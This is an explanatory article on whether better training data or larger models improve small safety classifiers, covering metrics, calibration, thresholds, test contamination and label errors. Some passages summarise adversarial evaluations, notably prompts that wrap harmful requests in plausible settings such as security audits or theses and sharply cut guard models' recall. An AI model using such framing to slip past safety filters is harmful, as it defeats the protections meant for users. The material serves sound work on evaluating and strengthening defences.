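# Better training data or a larger model: how to improve small safety classifiers

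## What safety classifiers do, and the two ways to improve them

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model that labels a prompt, a response or an AI agent's action as safe or unsafe. Companies that build products on large language models run one beside the main model to stop unsafe requests before the main model answers them and unsafe answers before a user reads them. The classifier often runs on every request, so a larger one makes the whole product slower and more expensive to run. Builders therefore want it small, with up to about 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When a small classifier makes too many mistakes, its builders can improve its training data or use a larger model.

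### Where the classifier sits and what it outputs

A classifier can check the prompt, the response or both. In the workflow Alibaba's Qwen team describes for its Qwen3Guard classifiers, the product sends each prompt to the main model and the classifier at the same time. If the classifier labels the prompt unsafe, the product can halt the conversation. Otherwise the main model starts to respond, and the product sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to the classifier as it is generated, so the product can cut off the response partway through. Other classifiers check a response only once it is complete.

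Judging a prompt and judging a response are different tasks. A request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe, but a response that refuses it is safe. Meta's first safety classifier, Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), handles both tasks with one model by changing the wording of the instruction. The input has four parts: guidelines that list the categories of harm, an instruction that names whose messages to judge, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, a second line listing the violated categories. Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", which developers can treat as safe or unsafe depending on their product's policy.

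The classifier usually bases its label on a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the content is to be unsafe. The product flags everything that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe content but also flags more harmless requests.

### How encoders and decoders produce a score

An encoder-based classifier scores an input in one pass. The encoder reads the whole input at once and condenses it into a vector of numbers, h. A small layer on top, called the classification head, multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights to get one raw value per class. The softmax function then turns these values into probabilities that sum to 1.

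A decoder generates its verdict as text, one token at a time. Llama Guard's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token serves as the score. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter classifier that does the same with "yes" and "no". A decoder that generates only its verdict is therefore not much slower than an encoder of equal size. It takes longer if it also generates categories or an explanation, because each additional token requires another pass through the model. Some classifiers combine the two designs, such as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which is a decoder with classification heads on its last layer.

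Builders make either kind by supervised fine-tuning: they take a base model, already pretrained on large amounts of text, and train it further on examples with known correct labels. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. For one example with label y (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and predicted probability p that it is unsafe, the loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and training minimises the average over all examples. If an example is unsafe and the model gives p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At p = 0.5 it is 0.69, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.6. A decoder has the same loss in another form, the sum of −log P(token) over the tokens of the correct verdict, with the input tokens left out.

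Label quality matters so much because the formula contains no check on whether y is right. Suppose an annotator marked a harmless prompt as unsafe and the model correctly gives it p = 0.01. The loss is 4.6, about forty times the loss on an example the model classifies correctly with 90% confidence, and training pushes the model towards the annotator's mistake.

### Precision, recall and the share of unsafe requests

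Take a test of 1,000 requests, half of them unsafe, with these results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Safe | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Recall is the share of unsafe requests that the classifier flags (450 / 500, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are unsafe (450 / 475, or 94.7%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 92.3%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe requests that the classifier flags (25 / 500, or 5%). When a classifier has several categories of harm, macro F1 averages the F1 of each category, so a rare category counts as much as any other. Micro F1 pools all decisions, so a rare category hardly affects it.

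A half-unsafe test set is typical of benchmarks. In the one that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built to compare guard models, 57% of the 1,993 prompts are unsafe. Real traffic looks nothing like this. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, reported that only 3.4% of randomly sampled production texts at OpenAI fell into any undesired category, and that 0.04% of sampled user prompts included self-harm. Here is the same classifier, with the same 90% recall and 5% FPR, on 100,000 requests at each of these rates:

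| Share unsafe | Unsafe, flagged | Safe, flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| 3.4% | 3,060 | 4,830 | 38.8% | 54.2% |
| 0.04% | 36 | 4,998 | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Recall and FPR each use only one row of the confusion matrix, so they stay put when the mix changes. Precision uses both rows. With b for the share of unsafe requests, r for recall and f for the FPR,

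precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

and when b is small, f decides almost everything. To hold 90% precision at 90% recall, this classifier would need an FPR of 0.35% where 3.4% of requests are unsafe, and about 0.004%, one false flag in 25,000 safe requests, where 0.04% are.

Measured detectors behave the same way. One detector of hijacked AI agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a random attack above a random non-attack 88% of the time. With a threshold aimed at 80% recall and attacks in 2% of cases, its precision is 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision rises to 11.7% if the safe cases are all ordinary and falls to 3.9% if they are all hard negatives, which are safe examples that closely resemble unsafe ones. A classifier's FPR therefore also depends on the kind of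 safe traffic it meets. Precision can be low even when the FPR is very low. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99.9% of benign interactions alone. With one attack per 1,000 interactions, its precision is only 47.4%.

### The data-centric route, the model-centric route and the base model

*Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (Jakubik, Vössing et al., 2022) distinguishes model-centric from data-centric work. Model-centric work keeps the dataset fixed and changes the model's type, architecture or training settings. For a safety classifier, that might mean going from 0.6 billion parameters to 4 billion, or from an encoder to a decoder. Data-centric work keeps the model fixed and changes the examples or their labels. The paper divides this into refining existing data, by correcting labels or removing bad examples,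 and extending it to cover missing cases.

Better training data and a larger model are complementary ways to improve a classifier. MIT's course page *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI* suggests fixing the obvious faults in the data, training a baseline, using that baseline to improve the dataset, and then trying other models. It warns against going straight from the baseline to other models. Changing only the data or only the model at each step also lets a team see which change helped. A team that relabels its data and doubles the size of its model at the same time may get a better classifier, but it will not know which change to repeat.

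The quality of the base model's pretraining is a third factor, and it is often overlooked. Two base models of equal size can differ greatly in what they were trained on and what they learned from it, and a change of model usually changes both size and pretraining. In the results of Wu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters reaches an F1 of 85.5% on prompts, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion reaches 73.1% and Llama Guard 4 with 12 billion reaches 66.5%. These results don't show that smaller is better, because the classifiers also differ in base model, training data and safety policy, and the effects can't be separated from the scores. Pretraining can still confound the comparison when the classifiers share a training set. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, acknowledges this about a 395-million-parameter encoder that outscored a 1.24-billion-parameter decoder but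 had newer pretraining. A clean test of size needs base models from one family, with the same pretraining recipe and the same fine-tuning data.

### History: from data-centric AI to Llama Guard, 2021 to 2023

The slogan "data-centric AI" dates from March 2021, when Andrew Ng, the founder of Landing AI, began using it in public. *Data-centric AI* (2023) credits his campaign with most of the idea's popularity. The standard example comes from his October 2021 talk, *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*. A steel plant's defect detector was stuck at 76% accuracy. Several teams worked on the model for months without any gain, and then one engineer worked on the data and raised accuracy above 90% in about two weeks. Part of the problem was that the labels were inconsistent. Two annotators drew boxes around the same kind of defect in different ways, although neither was wrong.

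Ng also gave a theoretical reason. With m training examples, error falls roughly as 1/m if the labels follow a consistent rule and as 1/√m if they are noisy. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes 10 times the data with consistent labels and 100 times with noisy ones. The argument applies most strongly to small datasets, and Ng was speaking of problems with 50 or 100 images. Ng said that consumer internet companies with 100 million images could include noisy data and let the noise average out. Datasets for safety classifiers fall between these sizes. The original Llama Guard had about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports 1.19 million training samples.

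OpenAI's moderation paper, which appeared in 2022 and at the AAAI conference in 2023, applied this kind of data work to safety. Markov and colleagues used a lightweight GPT decoder with eight classification heads, one per category of harm, but spent most of their effort on the data. They held regular sessions with annotators to settle borderline cases and rewrote the labelling instructions afterwards. They audited samples chosen by category and scored annotators by F1, because accuracy is misleadingly high when nearly everything is safe. To find wrong labels, they split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They audited a portion of the examples where model and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, they relabelled every disputed example.

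They also used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what humans label next. Each batch mixed random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained something undesired, against 3.4% of random ones, so labelling the same number of texts produced far more unsafe examples.

One of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of better data. They trained the same model on three growing datasets and measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. On about 90,000 public examples, AUPRC for hateful content was 0.417. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples, written from templates or by a model, raised it to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.843. For self-harm the figures were 0.063,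 0.086 and 0.621. Most of the gain came from examples that matched the test traffic. Adding data of the wrong kind could hurt, as when the synthetic set cut the score for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. They also tried a training method meant to make the model treat public and production text alike. It raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 on public data, but only from 0.621 to 0.632 once labelled production data was included. Model size was the same throughout, so these experiments don't show how much a larger model would have helped.

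In December 2023, Inan and colleagues at Meta argued that the small models behind existing moderation tools limited what those tools could do. They built Llama Guard by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the smallest version, which they chose largely for its lower running cost. On their own test prompts, Llama Guard scored an AUPRC of 0.945 against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service; on OpenAI's test set, it scored 0.847 against 0.856. Each classifier scored higher on data labelled under its own policy. Because Llama Guard differed from its rivals in size, training data and policy, these scores are weak evidence for the effect of size alone.

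In the same paper, Inan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard and the plain Llama 2 model on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations labeled for toxicity. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match plain Llama 2 trained on all of it. The two models had the same size and pretraining, so the difference comes from Llama Guard's earlier safety training, even though that training followed a different policy from ToxicChat's.

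### The range of sizes in 2026

Decoders of 7 to 12 billion parameters became the usual reference point after Llama Guard, but safety classifiers now vary much more in size. The smallest are encoders such as BERT-base, with about 0.11 billion parameters. The 18 guard models that Wu and colleagues compared have 0.5 to 20 billion, and ShieldGemma, Google's family of classifiers, includes a version with 27 billion.

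Models of more than 100 billion parameters also do this work, though seldom as a separate filter on live traffic. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how Qwen used a general model with 235 billion parameters to help label its training data, which is done once and offline. A classifier can also use signals from inside the main model. *PGuard* (2026) tests one on a main model with 122 billion parameters, nearly all of which the product has to run anyway.

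## Measuring a small classifier fairly

Small safety classifiers regularly outscore much larger ones on published tests. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, the company Astroware AI reports that its 0.8-billion-parameter classifier averages an F1 of 90.9% over seven benchmarks, against 70% for the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. Better training data could explain such a gap, but so could test examples that leaked into the training set, incorrect test labels, or a threshold tuned for only one of the models. A team has to rule out these other explanations before using the comparison to decide whether to spend on better data or a larger model.

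Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (*Baszta*, 2026) ran most of these checks on their own model and published the unfavorable results. Baszta is a 124-million-parameter encoder that labels Polish text in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They compared it with the 100-million-parameter version of Bielik Guard, an established Polish classifier. The two models are nearly the same size, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of size, but the faults the researchers found can distort any comparison between classifiers.

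### Class balance and the classifier that flags everything

The main test was Gadzi Język, a set of 520 adversarial Polish prompts. Of these, 505 involve crime, 43 hate, 31 self-harm, 18 sexual content and 4 vulgarity. A prompt can belong to several categories. Baszta scored a micro F1 of 0.927 and Bielik Guard 0.582.

A useless classifier does nearly as well as Baszta. Suppose it flags "crime" on every input and never flags anything else. In the 333 prompts that Górski and colleagues kept for their final comparison, 322 involve crime, and the five categories together have 375 positive labels. The useless classifier gets 322 labels right, wrongly flags 11 prompts and misses the other 53 labels:

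micro F1 = 2 × 322 / (2 × 322 + 11 + 53) = 0.910

Its macro F1 is only 0.197, because it scores zero in four of the five categories. Macro F1 is therefore the better measure here, but it is very noisy, because just four vulgar prompts determine a fifth of the score. When the team resampled the test prompts 2,000 times, the 95% interval for Baszta's macro F1 ran from 0.493 to 0.797.

On any safe-or-unsafe test, a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the unsafe share b, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). This baseline is 0.667 when half the prompts are unsafe, 0.726 when 57% are, and 0.985 when 97% are.

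### Thresholds tuned for one model only

Baszta's lead over Bielik Guard first appeared with thresholds tuned for Baszta in each category and Bielik Guard left at its default of 0.5. Górski and colleagues then tuned both on the same 187 prompts and tested both on the remaining 333. (The untuned comparison used a slightly different split.)

| | Baszta | Bielik Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1, only Baszta tuned | 0.927 | 0.582 |
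| Micro F1, both tuned | 0.929 | 0.903 |
| Macro F1, only Baszta tuned | 0.699 | 0.619 |
| Macro F1, both tuned | 0.712 | 0.782 |

Changing only Bielik Guard's thresholds eliminated Baszta's macro lead, raising Bielik Guard's F1 for hate from 0.045 to 0.478 and for crime from 0.587 to 0.946. Bielik Guard's new macro lead isn't reliable, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Baszta keeps a micro lead of 2.6 points (p = 0.011), but its team had tested five configurations against Bielik Guard and picked its best model on this same benchmark. Bielik Guard's score of 0.903 is also below the score of 0.910 for the classifier that always flags crime.

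The examples used for tuning matter as much as the tuning itself. Gadzi Język contains no safe prompts, so a threshold search that maximises F1 on it is barely penalised for flagging too much. The search set Baszta's crime threshold at 0.025, which made Baszta flag crime on 100% of safe text. The team then refitted the same model's thresholds on a mixed set in which about 39% of the examples were safe. The FPR on safe text fell to 5.5%, with a macro F1 of 0.952 on the held-out half of that set, while macro F1 on Gadzi Język fell from 0.700 to 0.496. The 5.5% may be optimistic, because the mixed set shares its sources and 4.7% of its texts with the training data.

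### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

A threshold of 0.5 is a poor common standard because models put their scores on different scales. One model may give 0.99 to nearly everything it flags, while another ranks the same prompts equally well but rarely goes above 0.4. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the label the model chose, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

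ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. Take 100 predictions. In 60 of them the model is 95% confident and right 80% of the time. In the other 40 it is 65% confident and right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides the model's raw value z by a constant T before turning it into a probability:

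p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Builders choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. In the example, T = 2 lowers the 95% confidence to 81%, the 65% confidence to 58%, and the ECE from 0.11 to about 0.02. No prediction crosses 0.5 and the scores keep their order, so the model gets no better at telling safe from unsafe.

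Safety classifiers need this correction. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets, and every one had an average ECE above 10%. Most were overconfident. Even a classifier with a high F1 could be poorly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Temperature scaling helped only modestly when they fitted T on one dataset and applied it to the others, lowering WildGuard's average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0%.

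Calibration can also differ with model size. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that model capacity strongly affects calibration, and that miscalibration can grow even as classification error falls. A large model and a small one may therefore have quite different trade-offs between missed attacks and false flags at the same threshold. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends temperature scaling before comparing the calibration of different models, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends.

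Temperature scaling keeps scores in order, so any decision made with a temperature and a threshold could also be made with some threshold alone. Yet Górski and colleagues found that Baszta's macro F1 rose from 0.603 with tuned thresholds alone to 0.699 when they added a temperature for each category. The threshold search probably explains the difference. Every threshold they list is a multiple of 0.025, and a crime threshold of 0.025 at their temperature of 4.3 equals a threshold of roughly 0.0000001 on the original scale, far below anything the search could otherwise have tried. This setting flagged crime on all safe text. Meanwhile, Baszta's ECE got slightly worse, rising from 0.092 to 0.107.

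### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A product team usually knows how many false flags it can live with. On a million safe requests a day, an FPR of 1% means 10,000 users wrongly blocked. So it makes sense to fix the FPR first and compare classifiers on the recall they reach there. The procedure takes three steps:

1. Score a held-out set of safe requests that resemble the product's own traffic.
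2. Set each model's threshold so that it flags 1% of them.
3. Measure each model's recall on unsafe requests at its own threshold.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't depend on the scale of a model's scores or the share of unsafe examples in the test, while F1 at a threshold of 0.5 depends on both. Suppose that at 0.5 model A catches 90% of unsafe requests and flags 10% of safe ones, while model B catches 75% and flags 1%. On a test where half the requests are unsafe, A has the higher F1, 90% against 85%. But if the product can flag at most 1% of safe requests, A needs a much higher threshold. Its recall might then drop to 60%, which would make B the better choice despite its lower F1.

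Averages over all thresholds can also hide how a classifier performs at very low false positive rates (FPRs), which are needed where false alarms do the most harm. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that accuracy and the area under a curve often mask this performance. It cites privacy research in which attacks with strong average accuracy identified nobody at realistic thresholds. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a classifier to local language and context, reports FPR because false positives in deployment hurt the user experience and raised maintenance costs.

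Tests on Polish text show how much the choice of measure can matter. On the Polish part of PolyGuardPrompts, where 44% of prompts are harmful, Górski and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.816 for HerBERT-PL-Guard, 0.766 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 0.475 for Bielik Guard. Bielik Guard's makers had tested the same systems on real user traffic, where only a few percent of requests are harmful. Bielik Guard ranked first in that test, with a precision of 77.7%, compared with 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 11.4% for Qwen3Guard. The makers judged each system by that system's own list of harms and didn't report recall, so their figures don't establish which is best. They do show that a team can't infer its false-flag rate in real use from a benchmark.

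Measuring recall at a fixed FPR requires a large set of safe prompts. With 250 safe prompts, the smallest measurable FPR above zero is 0.4%. With 1,000, a measured FPR of 1% is only ten false positives, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

The safe set must also be the right kind of text. With its thresholds unchanged, Baszta flagged 5.5% of ordinary safe text, 10.2% of the negatives in a cyberbullying test and 85.5% of the "neutral" posts in BAN-PL, a set of posts from a Polish social network. Moderators had left those neutral posts up, and many contain profanity.

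A well-chosen threshold can also become wrong later. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies small classifiers that read a main model's internal signals, and keeps their thresholds fixed when the main model changes. It counts a classifier as damaged if its FPR at least doubles or falls by at least half, a test that is also a useful alarm for any deployed filter.

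### Test examples in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test examples in the training data. It can inflate the score of any model trained on those examples, whatever its size. PL-Guard, a manually annotated Polish benchmark with 900 examples, 200 of them safe, cannot serve as an outside test for Baszta. Górski and colleagues compared its text with their training data and found 899 of the 900 examples there, because they had loaded the benchmark's test split as an ordinary training source. Baszta detected unsafe text in PL-Guard with an F1 of 0.997 and an FPR of 1.0%, but these figures do not show how well it classifies new text.

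The comparison excluded PL-Guard and the overlapping rows in two other benchmarks. Baszta and Bielik Guard each led on two of the four remaining benchmarks, but one of Bielik Guard's leads came with a false positive rate of 66%.

Test prompts can remain in the training data even after filtering. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared candidate training rows with several test sets by their three-word sequences, and some stages dropped any row with more than 50% overlap. A check after training still found 21.3% of the 1,964 Aegis 2.0 test prompts in the training data, including 176 substantial word-for-word copies. The check also can't find translated copies, which is a serious gap for multilingual classifiers.

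A sharp drop in a classifier's score on new data suggests contamination but doesn't prove it. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a 184-million-parameter detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen examples. Memorisation may partly explain the drop, but so may a difference in task. The detector was built to catch prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), while the unseen test consists largely of plain requests, half of them harmful.

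### How ten classifiers did on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts place a request in a plausible setting, such as a security audit, a thesis or a business negotiation. All nine classifiers with published scores on both sets were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

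The two sets have very different mixes, though. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, against 93% of the new ones. A classifier that rarely flags anything will score badly on the second set even if it has never memorised a single example. Recall avoids the problem. Young gives recall only for all prompts together, but just 10 of the new prompts are safe, so the published totals pin down the recall on each set to within a few points:

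| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | about 48% | 22–30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

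Qwen3Guard and WildGuard missed far more of the new attacks, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets. Its accuracy still fell by 26 points, entirely because the two sets have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts.

The falls in recall could also have causes other than contamination. Young acknowledges that the new prompts might be a different and harder kind of text. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example from a category meant to be refused, a customer asks to return an item late because of a grandmother's death. Few safety policies would treat that request as unsafe, so a classifier that lets it through is arguably correct.

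### Why the smaller models won

In the same test the smaller model beat the larger one within Llama Guard 3 and within ShieldGemma. The opposite happened in Granite Guardian, IBM's family, where the 8-billion-parameter model reached 81.0% accuracy and the 5-billion-parameter one 55.5%, though those two come from different releases. For the two families where the smaller model won, Young suggested that smaller models may overfit less. The recall and FPR of the four models point to other explanations:

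| Classifier | Accuracy, all prompts | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 4.1% |

The smaller Llama Guard flags over a third of safe prompts, while the larger one flags almost none. The smaller model is still more accurate on this test because 65% of the prompts are harmful. If fewer than about 48% were harmful, the larger model would be more accurate. At the 3.4% that Markov and colleagues found in production traffic, its accuracy would be 95%, compared with 64% for the smaller model.

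A rough calculation can also compare the two models at the same FPR. If the scores for safe and unsafe prompts are each normally distributed with equal spread, the 8-billion-parameter model would catch about 78% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 35.9%, where the 1-billion-parameter model catches 58%. Real scores may not follow that pattern, but the smaller Llama Guard probably just flags more prompts, and the calculation gives no evidence that it is better at telling safe prompts from harmful ones.

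Thresholds explain less of the ShieldGemma result. The same calculation lifts the larger model's recall from 32% to about 38% at the smaller model's FPR, still short of the smaller model's 45%. The larger model would have the higher accuracy only if under about 11% of prompts were harmful. The result still calls for caution, because the smaller model's lead disappears on the new prompts, where the two are within the margin of error. The smaller model's accuracy also ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% when Young changed the wording of the instruction that asks for a verdict. That 20.7-point range is far wider than the 7.7-point gap between the sizes, and the larger ShieldGemma didn't go through the same check.

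### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels can also reverse a ranking. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, mostly for image recognition. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example that was checked. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the test sets, and about 6% in the image benchmark ImageNet.

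Correcting the test labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it drastically changed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. Northcutt and colleagues found that on those images NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. Larger models seem to learn the annotators' systematic mistakes, which raises their scores on a test with the same mistakes. When the team gradually removed correctly labelled images, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once originally mislabelled images made up 9% of the test, up from 2.9%.

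That result may favour ResNet models, because the algorithm found the errors using ResNet-50's predictions and the corrected label in this subset is always the one the algorithm had proposed. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. Another limitation is that the 9% comes from a simulated mix.

Safety benchmarks probably have more errors than ImageNet, because people disagree about what is harmful. Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard disagreed with an English benchmark label. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, 51.5% were labelling mistakes, 45.6% were classifier errors and 2.9% were ambiguous. When the benchmark called a prompt harmful and HaloGuard called it safe, the label was wrong 77% of the time, as with "Tell me a joke about men". In the opposite case, the label was wrong only 3% of the time. With corrected labels, the F1 of the 0.8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.909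 to 0.953, and the share of harmful prompts it missed fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

The corrected scores aren't comparable with other classifiers' raw scores. Astroware judged the labels by its own written policy, which its synthetic training data also follows. It reviewed only HaloGuard's apparent failures, so prompts on which HaloGuard and the benchmark were both wrong still count as successes. In a fair audit, reviewers who can't see any model's verdict would relabel a random sample, and every model would be rescored on it. HaloGuard's 4-billion-parameter version led the smaller one by 1.2 points of F1 on the original labels and by 0.6 on the corrected ones, so label noise may account for part of even a small gap between model sizes.

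### Baszta's evidence on base model, data and training settings

Baszta's developers also ran experiments that bear on what to improve, and the same checks help in interpreting the results. They first trained four Polish-capable encoders on one dataset and compared their macro F1 on Gadzi Język. HerBERT reached 0.601, Polish RoBERTa 0.282, MMLW-RoBERTa 0.275 and XLM-RoBERTa 0.158. MMLW-RoBERTa had its own tuning run, while the other three used the same settings.

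The 32-point gap between base models is very large, but it may hold only for this training recipe. Bielik Guard also uses MMLW-RoBERTa and scored 0.619 with default thresholds and 0.782 with tuned ones, so the encoder evidently does well with different training data and a different loss function.

Gadzi Język's prompts are commands ("Write how..."), while most of the training text was statements, so Górski and colleagues next generated 340 synthetic crime prompts phrased as commands. They report that crime F1 rose from 0.675 to 0.985. A classifier that flags crime on all 520 prompts also scores exactly 0.985, and an earlier version of Baszta had already reached that score without the synthetic crime prompts.

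Their ablations are better evidence because each removes one part of the same training recipe. Leaving out the synthetic crime prompts lowered macro F1 by 4.6 points. Leaving out all synthetic data lowered it by 16.2 points, the largest drop of any ablation. The team had copied the style of the test, so some of the gain from synthetic data may be specific to Gadzi Język.

Another test for the effect used PolyGuardPrompts, which marks prompts that hide a request inside role-play or fiction. Baszta's F1 was 1.9 points lower on those prompts than on plain ones, and Bielik Guard's was 8.7 points lower. The interval for the difference between these two drops just includes zero, and the classifiers differ in many ways besides synthetic data.

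HerBERT-PL-Guard and Baszta have the same base encoder and 124 million parameters, so comparing them suggests how much training data can matter at a fixed size. On the Polish part of PolyGuardPrompts, HerBERT-PL-Guard reached an F1 of 0.816 with an FPR of 7.0%, compared with 0.562 and 35.7% for Baszta. Part of the gap may come from the benchmark's labels following the categories HerBERT-PL-Guard learned, and nobody has checked whether its training data includes examples from that benchmark.

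Training settings seemed to matter least. Across 62 trials with different learning rates, dropout, frozen layers and other settings, macro F1 on the validation set varied by less than 2 points. But the validation set resembles the training data, and small differences there can hide large ones elsewhere. Three later versions of Baszta differed only in how they weighted the categories or combined the encoder's outputs:

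| Version | Macro F1, validation | Macro F1, Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.911 | 0.699 |
| Extra weight on rare categories | 0.914 | 0.656 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.914 | 0.606 |

The standard version has the lowest validation score of the three and the highest score on Gadzi Język. The exact gaps are uncertain because the rare categories have few prompts, but a team that chose by validation score alone would have picked the version that did worst on unfamiliar prompts.

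## Finding out whether data or size is the limit

Published comparisons rarely change only the data or only the size. People cite three quite different results as evidence that a small model is enough:

- a small fine-tuned model beats a large model that has only a prompt to go on
- a small fine-tuned model beats a large one fine-tuned on different data
- a small fine-tuned model matches a large one fine-tuned on the same data

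Only a comparison between models trained on the same data isolates the effect of size. A large model that is only prompted has had no training on the task, and models fine-tuned on different data, such as HaloGuard and ShieldGemma, usually differ in other ways too.

### A fine-tuned 1B model against a prompted 70B model

Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, compared Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on text about mental health. They took 15,869 posts from public datasets and had GPT-3.5 write a safe, a borderline and an unsafe variant of each, then assign each unsafe variant to one of six harm categories. All four models classified the posts using a few-shot prompt, which contains instructions and a few labelled examples. The researchers fine-tuned only the 1-billion-parameter Llama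 model, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For reference, they also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of the encoder BERT.

These are the accuracies on the three harm categories with the most data:

| Model | Method | Drugs | Suicide and self-harm | Violence and hate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Few-shot prompt | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
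| Llama 8B | Few-shot prompt | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Llama 70B | Few-shot prompt | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 1B | Fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| DistilBERT | Fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

When the models are only prompted, size matters a great deal, and the 1B model seems to answer "suicide" every time. Fine-tuning brings it to the level of a model 70 times larger. The small model's two-point lead is well within the reported spread of 0.07, and it is still clearly worse on suicide and self-harm.

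We don't know how a fine-tuned 70B model would score, so the experiment can't show that increasing model size no longer helps. DistilBERT gives a better indication because it is far smaller than the 1B model but came within about two points of it after training on the same task. That suggests most of the performance came from the labelled examples, although the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

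The classifier trained on the examples probably learned some of GPT-3.5's labeling habits. For instance, a post about crushed pills could be labeled as drugs or as self-harm. Thousands of training examples show which label GPT-3.5 tends to choose, but the 70B model had only a handful in its prompt. The 70B model did worst on the drugs category.

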